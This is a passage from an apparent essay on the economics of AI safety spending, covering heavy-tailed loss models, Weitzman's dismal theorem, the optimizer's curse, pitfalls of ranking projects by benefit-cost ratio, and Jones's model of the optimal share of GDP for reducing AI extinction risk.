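| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Share of the average due to the worst 1% of losses |
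|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% |
| 0.8 | $2.4 million | Infinite | All of it |

The median hardly moves while the average goes from $3 million to infinity. We can see why by grouping losses into bands of $1–2 million, $2–4 million, $4–8 million and so on without limit. At an exponent of 1, each band is half as likely as the one before but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average, which is therefore infinite. At 0.8, each band adds about 15% more than the one before.

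No real loss is infinite, because the world contains only so much wealth. An analyst can therefore cap the losses, counting anything above the cap as equal to it. But the ROI then depends on the cap. Suppose a company expects one failure a year with an exponent of 0.8, and a $20 million safeguard prevents half of these failures:

| Cap on losses | Average loss | ROI of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
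| $1 billion | $16 million | −60% |
| $1 trillion | $75 million | 88% |
| $100 trillion | $195 million | 388% |
| $80 quadrillion (everyone alive, at $10 million each) | $754 million | 1,785% |

Only 1 failure in 250 costs more than $1 billion, so the company could operate for centuries without learning whether the first or second row is closer to the truth. Chen and Wang (2024) warn in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that bounding such a model can give varying or even misleading results.

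Without a cap on losses, ROI is undefined, because the expected loss is infinite with or without the safeguard and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. But a containment system that limited every failure to $1 billion would have an infinite ROI at any price, because it would replace an infinite expected loss with a finite one.

### Why past losses mislead

Even when the true average is finite, a company's records will probably understate it. At an exponent of 1.1, half of the $11 million average comes from losses above $1 billion, and only about 1 loss in 2,000 is that large. A company with 100 recorded losses has a 95% chance of having none that large. Its recorded average would then be around $5.5 million, and its safeguards would look half as valuable as they are.

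If the true average loss is infinite, more data doesn't help estimate it. The recorded average is always finite, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer. At an exponent of 0.8, a record 100 times as long typically gives an average about three times as high.

Chen and Wang list many real losses that fit such models. A study of banks' operational losses, which come from events such as fraud and system failures, estimated exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, two of them by a statistically significant margin. Estimates for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents run from 0.6 to 0.7, and cost overruns in IT projects can have exponents of 1 or less. If AI losses had an exponent of 0.65, the average loss in a survey 100 times as large as EY's would typically be about 12 times EY's $4.4 million.

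This had practical consequences for banks, which were being encouraged to model their own operational losses. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to how infinite average losses affect diversification and risk management. In the LDA, or loss distribution approach, a bank combines the frequency and size of its losses. If one business line has an infinite average loss, the average loss for the whole bank is also infinite.

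Pooling losses can also increase each member's risk. If ten companies with independent losses and an exponent of 0.8 share them equally, each company's chance of having to pay any given very large sum rises by about 60%. Returns average out over many safeguards only if the average exists, which undermines the argument that a government can rely on expected values because it funds many safeguards.

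It is hard to tell from data whether the average loss is finite. Analysts estimate the tail exponent from the largest losses on record, often the top 1–5%. With 1,000 losses, the top 5% is only 50 cases, and an estimate of 0.9 from those cases has a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 1.15. The average is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less, so this range doesn't settle the question. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit several kinds of loss better overall, but adds that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real dataset.

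### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An analyst who has to learn about a risk from limited data can end up with a heavy tail without assuming one. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how this happens in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and called the result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman sets consumption today at 1 and lets *C* be uncertain consumption about two centuries from now. He asks how much people would give up today for one small extra unit that is certain to arrive then. The poorer the future turns out to be, the more that unit is worth. In a common utility function its worth, or marginal utility, is $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures risk aversion. If $\eta$ is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. With *Y* standing for the logarithm of *C*, and $\beta$ for the discount on future utility, the price people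 would pay is:

$$E[M] = \beta\,E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

If *Y* follows a bell curve with a known average $\mu$ and a known spread *s*, the price is finite:

$$E[M] = \beta\,e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2 s^2/2}$$

Now suppose nobody knows the spread. Before seeing their *n* past observations, people gave each possible spread a weight proportional to $s^{-k}$. To predict the future, they average the bell curve over every spread the data leave possible. Some of those spreads are very wide, so the averaged curve has a heavier tail than any single bell curve. Far out in the bad tail, its height falls only in proportion to $1/|Y|^{n+k}$.

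Marginal utility grows much faster than that, as $e^{\eta|Y|}$. The price adds up the product of the two:

$$\frac{e^{\eta |Y|}}{|Y|^{\,n+k}}$$

However large *n* and *k* are, the top of this fraction eventually outgrows the bottom, and the price is infinite. More data only makes this happen at a lower level of consumption. If $\eta$ is 2 and *n* + *k* is 20, the fraction starts to rise when *Y* reaches about −10, where someone who now spends $56,000 a year would spend about $2.50. The price is therefore infinite because of levels of consumption at which everyone would already be dead.

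Weitzman deals with this by adding a floor, a level of consumption below which people count as dead. He ties it to $\lambda$, a counterpart of the VSL for civilisation as a whole, measured in multiples of consumption. When $\eta$ is 2, the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a more valuable civilisation has a lower floor. The theorem states that, for any fixed *n* and *k*:

$$\lim_{\lambda \to \infty} E[M \mid \lambda] = +\infty$$

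For any finite amount of data, no single upper bound on the price holds for every possible value of civilisation. The proof works for any utility function in which relative risk aversion (the general version of $\eta$) stays above zero as consumption approaches zero, so people needn't be strongly risk-averse. But the theorem doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe or show that society should spend everything on preventing one. If $\lambda$ is fixed, the price converges to its correct finite value as data accumulate.

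A simpler example from Weitzman shows how much $\lambda$ matters. Suppose there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that ends all life, and people can pay to remove it. When $\eta$ is 2, the largest share of consumption they would give up is:

$$\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

For a 0.5% risk, they would pay a third of their consumption if $\lambda$ is 100, roughly an individual's value of a statistical life (VSL). They would pay 83% if $\lambda$ is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000. These shares are large partly because people must pay out of a single period's consumption rather than spread the payment over 40 years. Nobody knows which value of $\lambda$ is right for a civilisation.

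### Objections from Nordhaus and others

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. He imagined that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. This kind of function, with $\eta$ above 1, implies that the world should pay however unlikely the collision is, even at odds of 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* puts the odds in this example at 1 in 100 billion. If the life of each person alive is valued at $10 million, removing a risk that small is worth about $800,000.

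Actual governments are much less cautious. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* summarises Nordhaus's evidence, including the small US asteroid budget that Posner criticised. This is good evidence that people don't treat extinction as infinitely bad, although it doesn't show that the budget was the right size. Nordhaus also pointed out that the same reasoning applies to bioengineered diseases, rogue computers and "enslavement by advanced robots". If preventing each of them were worth an unlimited sum, a government couldn't use the theory to decide how to divide its budget among them.

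Another objection to Weitzman's proof is that it doesn't model any policy, which is close to Parson's objection to Posner. For example, if no measure can stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids don't affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss.

Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history by examining falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He used a simpler model in which 1/*C* follows a Pareto distribution and the price stays finite as long as the tail exponent is greater than $\eta$. His estimates of the exponent ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail was not heavy enough to trigger the theorem. If $\eta$ is 2, however, the lowest estimate is only slightly above the threshold. These were also national disasters, during which other countries could still trade and send aid.

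*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) sorts the objections into three groups, by whether they dispute the theorem's relevance to policy, its heavy tails or its utility function. Millner finds only the last group convincing.

Critics who dispute its relevance point out that an infinite price for the first small unit set aside for the future doesn't imply an infinite budget. Once people have set aside a modest reserve, nobody's consumption can fall to zero, and the next unit has an ordinary price. Millner replies that this assumes the reserve is certain to survive. If the catastrophe could destroy it too, there may again be no limit to the total people would pay. This reply seems even stronger for AI than for climate change, since an AI safeguard can fail in the disaster it was bought for.

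Nordhaus disputed the heavy tail, arguing that ice-core records rule out more than about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Such a firm upper limit would thin the tail. Millner answers that the expected loss can be infinite without a heavy tail. With this utility function and $\eta$ of 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption, such as from extinction, makes the expected loss infinite.

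That leaves the utility function, which Millner thinks economists should replace.

### What a bound repairs

If utility has a lowest possible value, extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Every expected loss is then finite, so an analyst can compare safeguards again, but choosing that lowest value is difficult.

Millner tries a utility function that in effect adds a fixed amount, $\nu$, to everyone's consumption, which keeps marginal utility finite at zero. In his example, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as $\nu$ rises from 0.001 to 1, then changes little above 1. He considers values above 1 perfectly reasonable, but someone who thinks extinction is far worse than poverty could defend a smaller one.

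Millner also cites the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, changing what happens in sufficiently improbable events can't reverse the ranking. But how improbable they must be depends on the bound. The original $20 million safeguard has a net benefit of $5 million a year. If extinction costs $80 quadrillion, a side effect that raised the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 16 billion would cancel that benefit.

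Millner shows that even if each person's utility is bounded, the total for society can still be infinite if a few people are extremely averse to risk, because their losses dominate the sum. He also objects to representing extinction as zero consumption, because that describes a world of starving people rather than a world without people. He prefers to score a population as its size times the amount by which average utility exceeds a fixed minimum. An empty world then scores zero, so extinction is a finite loss.

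Capping the losses directly has similar effects. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, describes how the economist Simon Dietz ran a standard climate model with losses capped at 99% of consumption. On a path that stabilised greenhouse gases, the average harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide came to $224 or $378, depending on how he treated future generations and risk. The US government had estimated $43 with the same model, although it used a higher discount rate. Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to include such catastrophes, but acknowledges that pricing a civilisation is harder than pricing a life, because a civilisation may be worth more than the sum of the lives in it.

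In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), Weitzman replied that his critics had concentrated on the wrong problem, and he called infinity a "side show". Anyone can replace it with a large finite number, but that number will depend on details that nobody can check. He compared a Pareto curve with a bell curve for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the Pareto curve gave 1.4% and the bell curve 0.00007%, a 20,000-fold difference. Data from the middle of the range can't show which curve is right.

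### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Even a finite expected loss can come almost entirely from an extremely unlikely outcome. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that every way of handling such cases has a serious drawback.

Suppose a programme is certain to save 1,000 lives. Someone offers to replace it with one that has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nobody. This looks like a good trade. The next offer again multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million. There are only three ways to respond:

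- **Reckless:** Accept every trade, and so give up 1,000 certain lives for a minute chance of saving an unimaginable number. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved has to do this.
- **Timid:** Refuse at some point, however many lives the next programme might save. A person whose scale of value stops at 10 billion lives would rather save 10 billion for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion.
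- **Inconsistent:** Approve of every trade but still prefer the first programme to the last. Someone could then lead this person through all 2,000 trades and charge them to go back to the start.

Bounded utility is a timid approach. Besides leading to strange refusals, it makes the value of saving a million people depend on how many others exist, including people the programme could never affect.

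Another timid approach is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a 56-year-old man has roughly this chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version with a much lower threshold. The rule lets us ignore Nordhaus's asteroid, and it matches how most people treat very small risks in daily life.

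But the answer depends on how an analyst divides up the risk. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day for 30 years ignores a 67% chance of dying in that time. An AI developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk could likewise dismiss it by considering one day at a time, or by dividing it into 20 kinds of failure, much as with Posner's discount for very small risks. Ignoring small probabilities also goes wrong when many people each make a small contribution. If 10,000 donors each lower a risk by 1 in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, but each would conclude that their own donation does nothing.

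An analyst could avoid some of these problems by applying the threshold to total risk over a long period and to everyone's combined contributions. This version seems the most defensible, but the analyst still has to choose the threshold, the period and the group.

### How much of this applies to AI

Many experts estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI in percentage points, well outside the range where the paradox is troubling. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call probabilities below 5% "extremely unlikely", but that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also below 5%. Even someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% can support spending on AI safety without being reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

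The probabilities become tiny again when we estimate the effect of a single project. A $1 million grant might lower the risk by 1 in 40 million. If it is one of many grants that together remove a noticeable share of a 1% risk, funding it is no stranger than contributing to a flood wall. The paradox is a bigger problem for a donor who believes the total risk is minute and supports the grant only because of trillions of possible future lives.

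The shape of the tail is a problem at any probability. The opening example assumed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a failure costing exactly $50 billion. Suppose instead that $50 billion is the smallest such failure, that larger ones follow a Pareto distribution up to a cap of $80 quadrillion, and that the $20 million safeguard halves the chance of failures of every size:

| Size of failures | Average failure | ROI of the safeguard |
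|---|---|---|
| Always $50 billion | $50 billion | 25% |
| Exponent of 2 | $100 billion | 150% |
| Exponent of 1.5 | $150 billion | 275% |
| Exponent of 1.1 | $430 billion | 975% |
| Exponent of 0.8 | $4.2 trillion | About 10,300% |

The chance of a failure and the safeguard are the same in every row. Nobody has seen enough AI failures of this size to estimate the exponent.

Weitzman argued that such doubt should make people more cautious, because a mistake about a heavy tail leads to far larger losses than a mistake about a thin one. An analyst who is 90% sure that failures always cost $50 billion, but allows a 10% chance that the exponent is 0.8, should expect an ROI of about 1,050%. This argument is good as long as some evidence supports the heavy tail, as it does for cyber losses, because otherwise anyone could justify a budget by inventing a terrible enough possibility.

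ROI also depends on whether the safeguard works on the largest failures, but a safety team is likely to test it on smaller ones. If it prevented half of the failures costing less than $1 trillion but none of the larger ones, its ROI in the bottom row would fall from about 10,300% to about 310%.

A smooth curve may not describe the worst AI risks. Even with an exponent of 0.8, the curve in the table puts the yearly chance of an $80 quadrillion loss at about 1 in 90 million. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' estimate is higher. If either group is right, extinction is a separate danger with its own causes, and it adds about a thousand times as much to the expected loss as everything else on the curve. Even a careful curve fit to ordinary AI incidents would then leave out most of the risk.

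## Why ranking projects by their ratio can pick the wrong ones

Suppose an analyst knows how likely each failure is, how far each safeguard lowers the risk and what the harm is worth, so every ROI is correct. A funder who picks the projects with the highest ROI can still choose badly, because a ratio doesn't show the size of the gain.

### A better ratio with a smaller gain

A $1 million project that avoids $10 million in losses has a benefit-cost ratio of 10 and an ROI of 900%. A $100 million project that avoids $300 million in losses has a ratio of 3 and an ROI of 200%. But the net benefit is $9 million for the small project and $200 million for the large one. If these are two versions of the same safeguard and a developer can install only one, it should install the expensive version, because the extra $99 million avoids another $290 million in losses.

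The problem is worse when a team can choose its own budget. The first dollars spent usually prevent the most loss, so a safety team whose managers judge it by ROI can improve its score by spending less. In the earlier example of Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule, a firm with an expected loss of $10 million does best by spending $3.68 million, for an ROI of 72% and a net benefit of $2.64 million. If it spent only $100,000, its ROI would rise to 168%, but its net benefit would fall to about $168,000.

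Ratios do rank projects correctly when the budget is fixed and the funder can buy any fraction of a project at the same return. Suppose a funder has $100 million and three options:

| Project | Cost | Avoided loss | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $60 million | $180 million | 3.0 | $120 million |
| Monitoring | $50 million | $140 million | 2.8 | $90 million |
| Security | $50 million | $135 million | 2.7 | $85 million |

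If projects can be funded in part, the funder should buy all of the testing and four-fifths of the monitoring, for a net benefit of $192 million. No other split does better, because a dollar moved to a project with a lower ratio avoids less loss. If each project must be funded in full or not at all, a funder who starts with the highest ratio buys the testing and has $40 million left, which is too little to buy another project. The net benefit is then $120 million, whereas buying monitoring and security instead would have given $175 million.

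A foundation that makes many small research grants is close to the divisible case, since it can pay for one more researcher or one fewer. It should still use the ratio for the next dollar, which may be much lower than the project's average so far. A secure data centre is closer to all or nothing, because a half-finished one protects very little.

The US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on analysing regulations, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), called the benefit-cost ratio "not a meaningful indicator of net benefits" and told federal agencies not to use it as one. OMB went back to the 2003 version in February 2025, but this probably changed little for ratios, since OMB's guide to regulatory impact analysis also favours net benefits. A companion document, Circular A-94, is more relevant to a budget increase for a body such as CAISI because it covers federal spending programmes. OMB's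 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of that circular in April 2025.

The UK has also been trying to reduce officials' reliance on the ratio. In *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, HM Treasury denies that it allocates money by simply ranking projects with different objectives by their ratios. Under the 2026 Green Book, officials should not judge value for money by a threshold, and a project with a ratio below 1 may still be worth funding, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. This makes sense when an important benefit, such as national security, has no price. A safeguard against AI-assisted attacks could have a low ratio because its main benefit is missing from the calculation.

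### Which side of the division a side effect goes on

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, avoids $30 million in losses and delays a product launch, which costs the company another $10 million. An analyst who adds the delay to the costs gets a benefit-cost ratio of 30/20, or 1.5. One who subtracts it from the benefits gets 20/10, or 2. The ROI is therefore 50% or 100%, while the net benefit is $10 million either way. OMB gave this as another reason to be wary of ratios.

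The choice can't make a worthwhile project look wasteful, because a ratio above 1 stays above 1 under either convention, but it can change how projects rank. A rival safeguard that costs $10 million, avoids $18 million in losses and causes no delay has a ratio of 1.8. It ranks above the original safeguard under one convention and below it under the other, although its net benefit is only $8 million.

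Savings can distort the ratio even more. Suppose a $10 million monitoring tool avoids $30 million in losses and saves $9 million in staff time. If the analyst counts the staff time as a benefit, the ROI is 290%. If the analyst subtracts it from the cost instead, the cost falls to $1 million and the ROI rises to 2,900%. A vendor could use the same estimates and advertise the higher figure.

An analyst dividing up a fixed budget can decide which costs belong in the denominator by including only those paid from that budget. If the safety team doesn't pay for the delayed launch, the right ratio for ranking its projects is 2. This rule gives different answers for different budgets, so it doesn't make ratios from two organisations comparable.

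### Averaging before or after dividing

When a project's cost is uncertain, its ratio can also depend on when the analyst takes the average. Suppose a safeguard avoids $50 million in losses and is equally likely to cost $10 million or $40 million. Dividing the benefit by the average cost of $25 million gives a ratio of 2. Calculating the two possible ratios, 5 and 1.25, and then averaging them gives 3.1. The average net benefit is $25 million whether the analyst averages before or after subtracting the cost.

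The lower ratio measures the return on the total spending. A funder who paid for 100 such safeguards would expect to spend $2.5 billion and avoid $5 billion in losses. Averaging the ratios instead gives the cheap safeguards as much weight as the expensive ones, even though the expensive ones account for four-fifths of the spending.

If the cost is known and only the benefit is uncertain, averaging before or after dividing by the cost gives the same result. This is common in AI safety, where a funder usually knows the budget and has to guess the effect. But averaging after dividing is misleading when people report cost per life saved instead. A $1 billion programme that is equally likely to save 1,000 or 99,000 lives saves 50,000 on average, at $20,000 each. The two possible costs per life, $1 million and about $10,100, average about $505,000. If there is any chance that the programme saves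 nobody, the average cost per life is infinite, and saving nobody is the most likely result of many safeguards against rare disasters.

### The optimizer's curse

Analysts rarely know a project's benefits exactly, and a project is more likely to rank first if the error in its estimate happens to be in its favour. The top-ranked project will therefore do worse on average than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

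If three options are all truly worth zero and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the bias, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, people who pick the highest estimate choose the best option 73% of the time and are disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed.

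The bias can be much larger for ratios, because errors in their inputs multiply. Suppose a funder assesses 100 projects that all have a true benefit-cost ratio of 1, so each only recovers its cost. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. (In technical terms, the logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.) The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the best reported ratio is about:

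$$e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

The funder would expect an ROI of 1,100% from a project whose true ROI is zero. If the estimates were typically off by a factor of ten, which is realistic for rare catastrophes, the highest reported ratio would be about 300.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate *V* with what the funder would have expected before seeing it, $\mu$. This is a Bayesian correction, meaning that it treats the estimate as evidence to weigh against a prior belief:

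$$\hat{v} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of the projects' true effects. The pseudonymous blogger titotal works through an example with charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). The true effects have a spread of 100 lives per $1 million, the errors have a spread of 50, and the prior expectation is that a charity has no effect. The weight $\alpha$ is then 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors have a spread of 200, the weight is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

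A funder can apply the formula to the logarithms of the ratios. If true ratios centre on 1 and vary as much as the errors do, the weight is 0.5, and a reported ratio of 12 shrinks to its square root, about 3.5. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten while true ratios vary by a factor of only 2.7, the 12 shrinks to about 1.5. In the example with 100 projects, the true ratios don't vary, so the weight is zero and the 12 shrinks to 1.

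The curse can lead to bad choices or only to disappointment, depending on how reliable the estimates are. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the decision may be sound even though the expected payoff is too high. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because the correction then shrinks them by the same proportion and does not change their order.

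Correcting for error can change the ranking when some estimates are much less reliable than others. To show this, titotal simulated 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative group's estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Donors who ignored the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as those who followed the raw ranking. Donors who applied the correction picked a well-studied charity 90% of the time and did better than donors who used either of the other strategies.

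One comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises the same concern about AI safety research, whose value is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. But titotal's result depends on the two groups being equally good on average, which may not be true of AI safety and cash transfers. A reader of *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* makes a similar objection to a toy model of existential threats. The model assumes that almost no threats are very probable, and it cannot be updated on evidence. Someone with good independent reasons to think that AI is dangerous should start from a higher prior, so the correction will reduce their estimate less.

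Choosing that starting point is difficult, as titotal acknowledges. Nobody observes the true effects of most projects, so nobody can measure how much they vary. An extreme estimate is more likely to be a mistake if the errors have a heavy tail, and more likely to be real if the true effects do. Estimates that share an assumption can also be wrong together, which weakens the curse because the shared error gives no project an advantage over the others.

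Funders can make a rougher adjustment. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because nearly all the evidence for their effect on income comes from follow-ups to one experiment. It does not adjust explicitly for the optimizer's curse and argues that its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. AI safety funders have no comparable experiments to scrutinise. They can probably still use ratios to compare similar AI safety projects, because the errors in those estimates are about equally large. But a raw ratio of 12 for AI safety research is much weaker evidence than a ratio of 12 for malaria nets.

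### When averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting another

So far, we have calculated each project's ratio as if it were the only project. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach fails for catastrophes large enough to change how rich a society is. They find that a society may do best by averting only some of the catastrophes it faces, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost of averting it.

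In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at that date. They set risk aversion ($\eta$ in Weitzman's model) at 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/*C* for the two dates, where *C* is consumption. Welfare is always negative here, and closer to zero is better.

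| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

While both catastrophes threaten, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one. Averting each costs 35%, so an analyst who judged the projects separately would approve both. But society does best by averting exactly one, because averting the other is then worth only 33% of consumption, which is less than the cost.

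When there are two catastrophic threats, removing one makes protection against the other less valuable. This is because a looming catastrophe makes the future poorer, and poorer people value each remaining unit of consumption more.

The full model has any number of catastrophes, which strike at random and can recur. For each catastrophe *i*, let $w_i$ be the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert it, and $\tau_i$ the share that averting it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in utility:

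$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta} - 1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta} - 1$$

They show that society should avert the set of catastrophes *S* with the highest score:

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} B_i}{\prod_{i \in S} (1 + K_i)}$$

In their summary, benefits add but costs multiply. If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if:

$$\frac{B_2}{K_2} > 1 + B_1$$

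Averting catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if its ratio exceeds a threshold that is above 1 and rises with the benefit of averting catastrophe 1. An analyst who looked at catastrophe 2 alone would set the threshold at 1.

One of their examples, with two catastrophes called a flood and a plague here, shows how the project with the highest ratio can be the wrong choice. Averting the flood has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, a ratio of 20. Averting the plague has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4, a ratio of 9.

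| Catastrophes averted | One plus benefits | Combined cost factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flood only | 9 | 1.4 | 6.43 |
| Plague only | 37 | 5 | 7.40 |
| Both | 45 | 7 | 6.43 |

Society should avert the plague and accept the flood, even though averting the flood has more than twice the ratio. A funder who began by averting the flood would see no gain from also averting the plague, and would miss the best choice. There is no general shortcut, so an analyst may have to score every combination of projects, and seven catastrophes give 128 combinations.

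As with the fixed budget, ratios work better when projects are divisible. If society can pay to make a catastrophe less frequent instead of averting it completely, and the cost rises steadily with the reduction, society can rank catastrophes by benefit divided by the logarithm of 1 + *K*. In this example, society should avert the flood completely and make the plague 37% less frequent.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They do not include AI, and they call their estimates speculative. The benefit of averting each threat exceeds the cost. But if $\eta$ is 2, society should avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. If $\eta$ is 4, it should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Greater risk aversion (a higher $\eta$) favours action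 on climate change because they assume that a climate catastrophe is rare but very severe.

A single $20 million safeguard costs far too little to raise these problems, but many small projects together can raise them. Suppose society faces a large number of identical threats. It would give up as much as 2% of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each one costs 1.5%. Society should avert only 17 of them if $\eta$ is 2, and only 6 if $\eta$ is 4. A government that approved every project with a ratio above 1 would therefore spend too much, even if its figures for each project were correct.

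The model is less suited to human extinction because it assumes that people survive each catastrophe with less to consume, and it gives no finite answer if losses are too heavy-tailed. When people would survive the threats, a second threat makes it more valuable to avert the first. With extinction, a second threat can make it less valuable, because saving humanity from one cause achieves less if another soon destroys it. Suppose other causes have a 20% chance of ending humanity this century. A programme that removes a separate 1% risk from AI lowers the total risk by only 0.8 percentage points, so an analyst who considered AI alone would overstate the benefit by a quarter.

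## What published calculations say society should spend

Researchers have published three calculations of how much society should spend on preventing catastrophes such as an AI disaster. Charles Jones estimates the best share of GDP to spend. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley calculate a benefit-cost ratio for one package of measures. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate how much people would pay to remove the risk from AI completely. All of these researchers conclude that society spends far too little, but they make very different assumptions about what the money would achieve.

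### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical American who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on AI safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI may kill everyone, with a probability $\delta(x)$ that falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V \qquad \text{where } c + x = y$$

Here $u(c)$ is the utility of consuming now, *V* is the utility of the rest of life if the person survives, and $\beta$ discounts it to the present. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much utility as it brings:

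$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy, times the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives a formula for *s*, the share of income to spend:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \varepsilon \times \delta \times v$$

The effectiveness of spending, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk and considers an effectiveness of at least 0.01 plausible. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and *v* gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. In January 2025 Jones wrote that spending at least this share of GDP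 was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

For the full model, he replaces the single effectiveness figure with a curve and chooses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nothing is spent | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
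| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

At baseline, half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's reach, and each year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of the other half. After the country has spent *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is:

$$0.5\% + 0.5\% \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

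| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future generations count for twice as much as people alive today | 29.5% |

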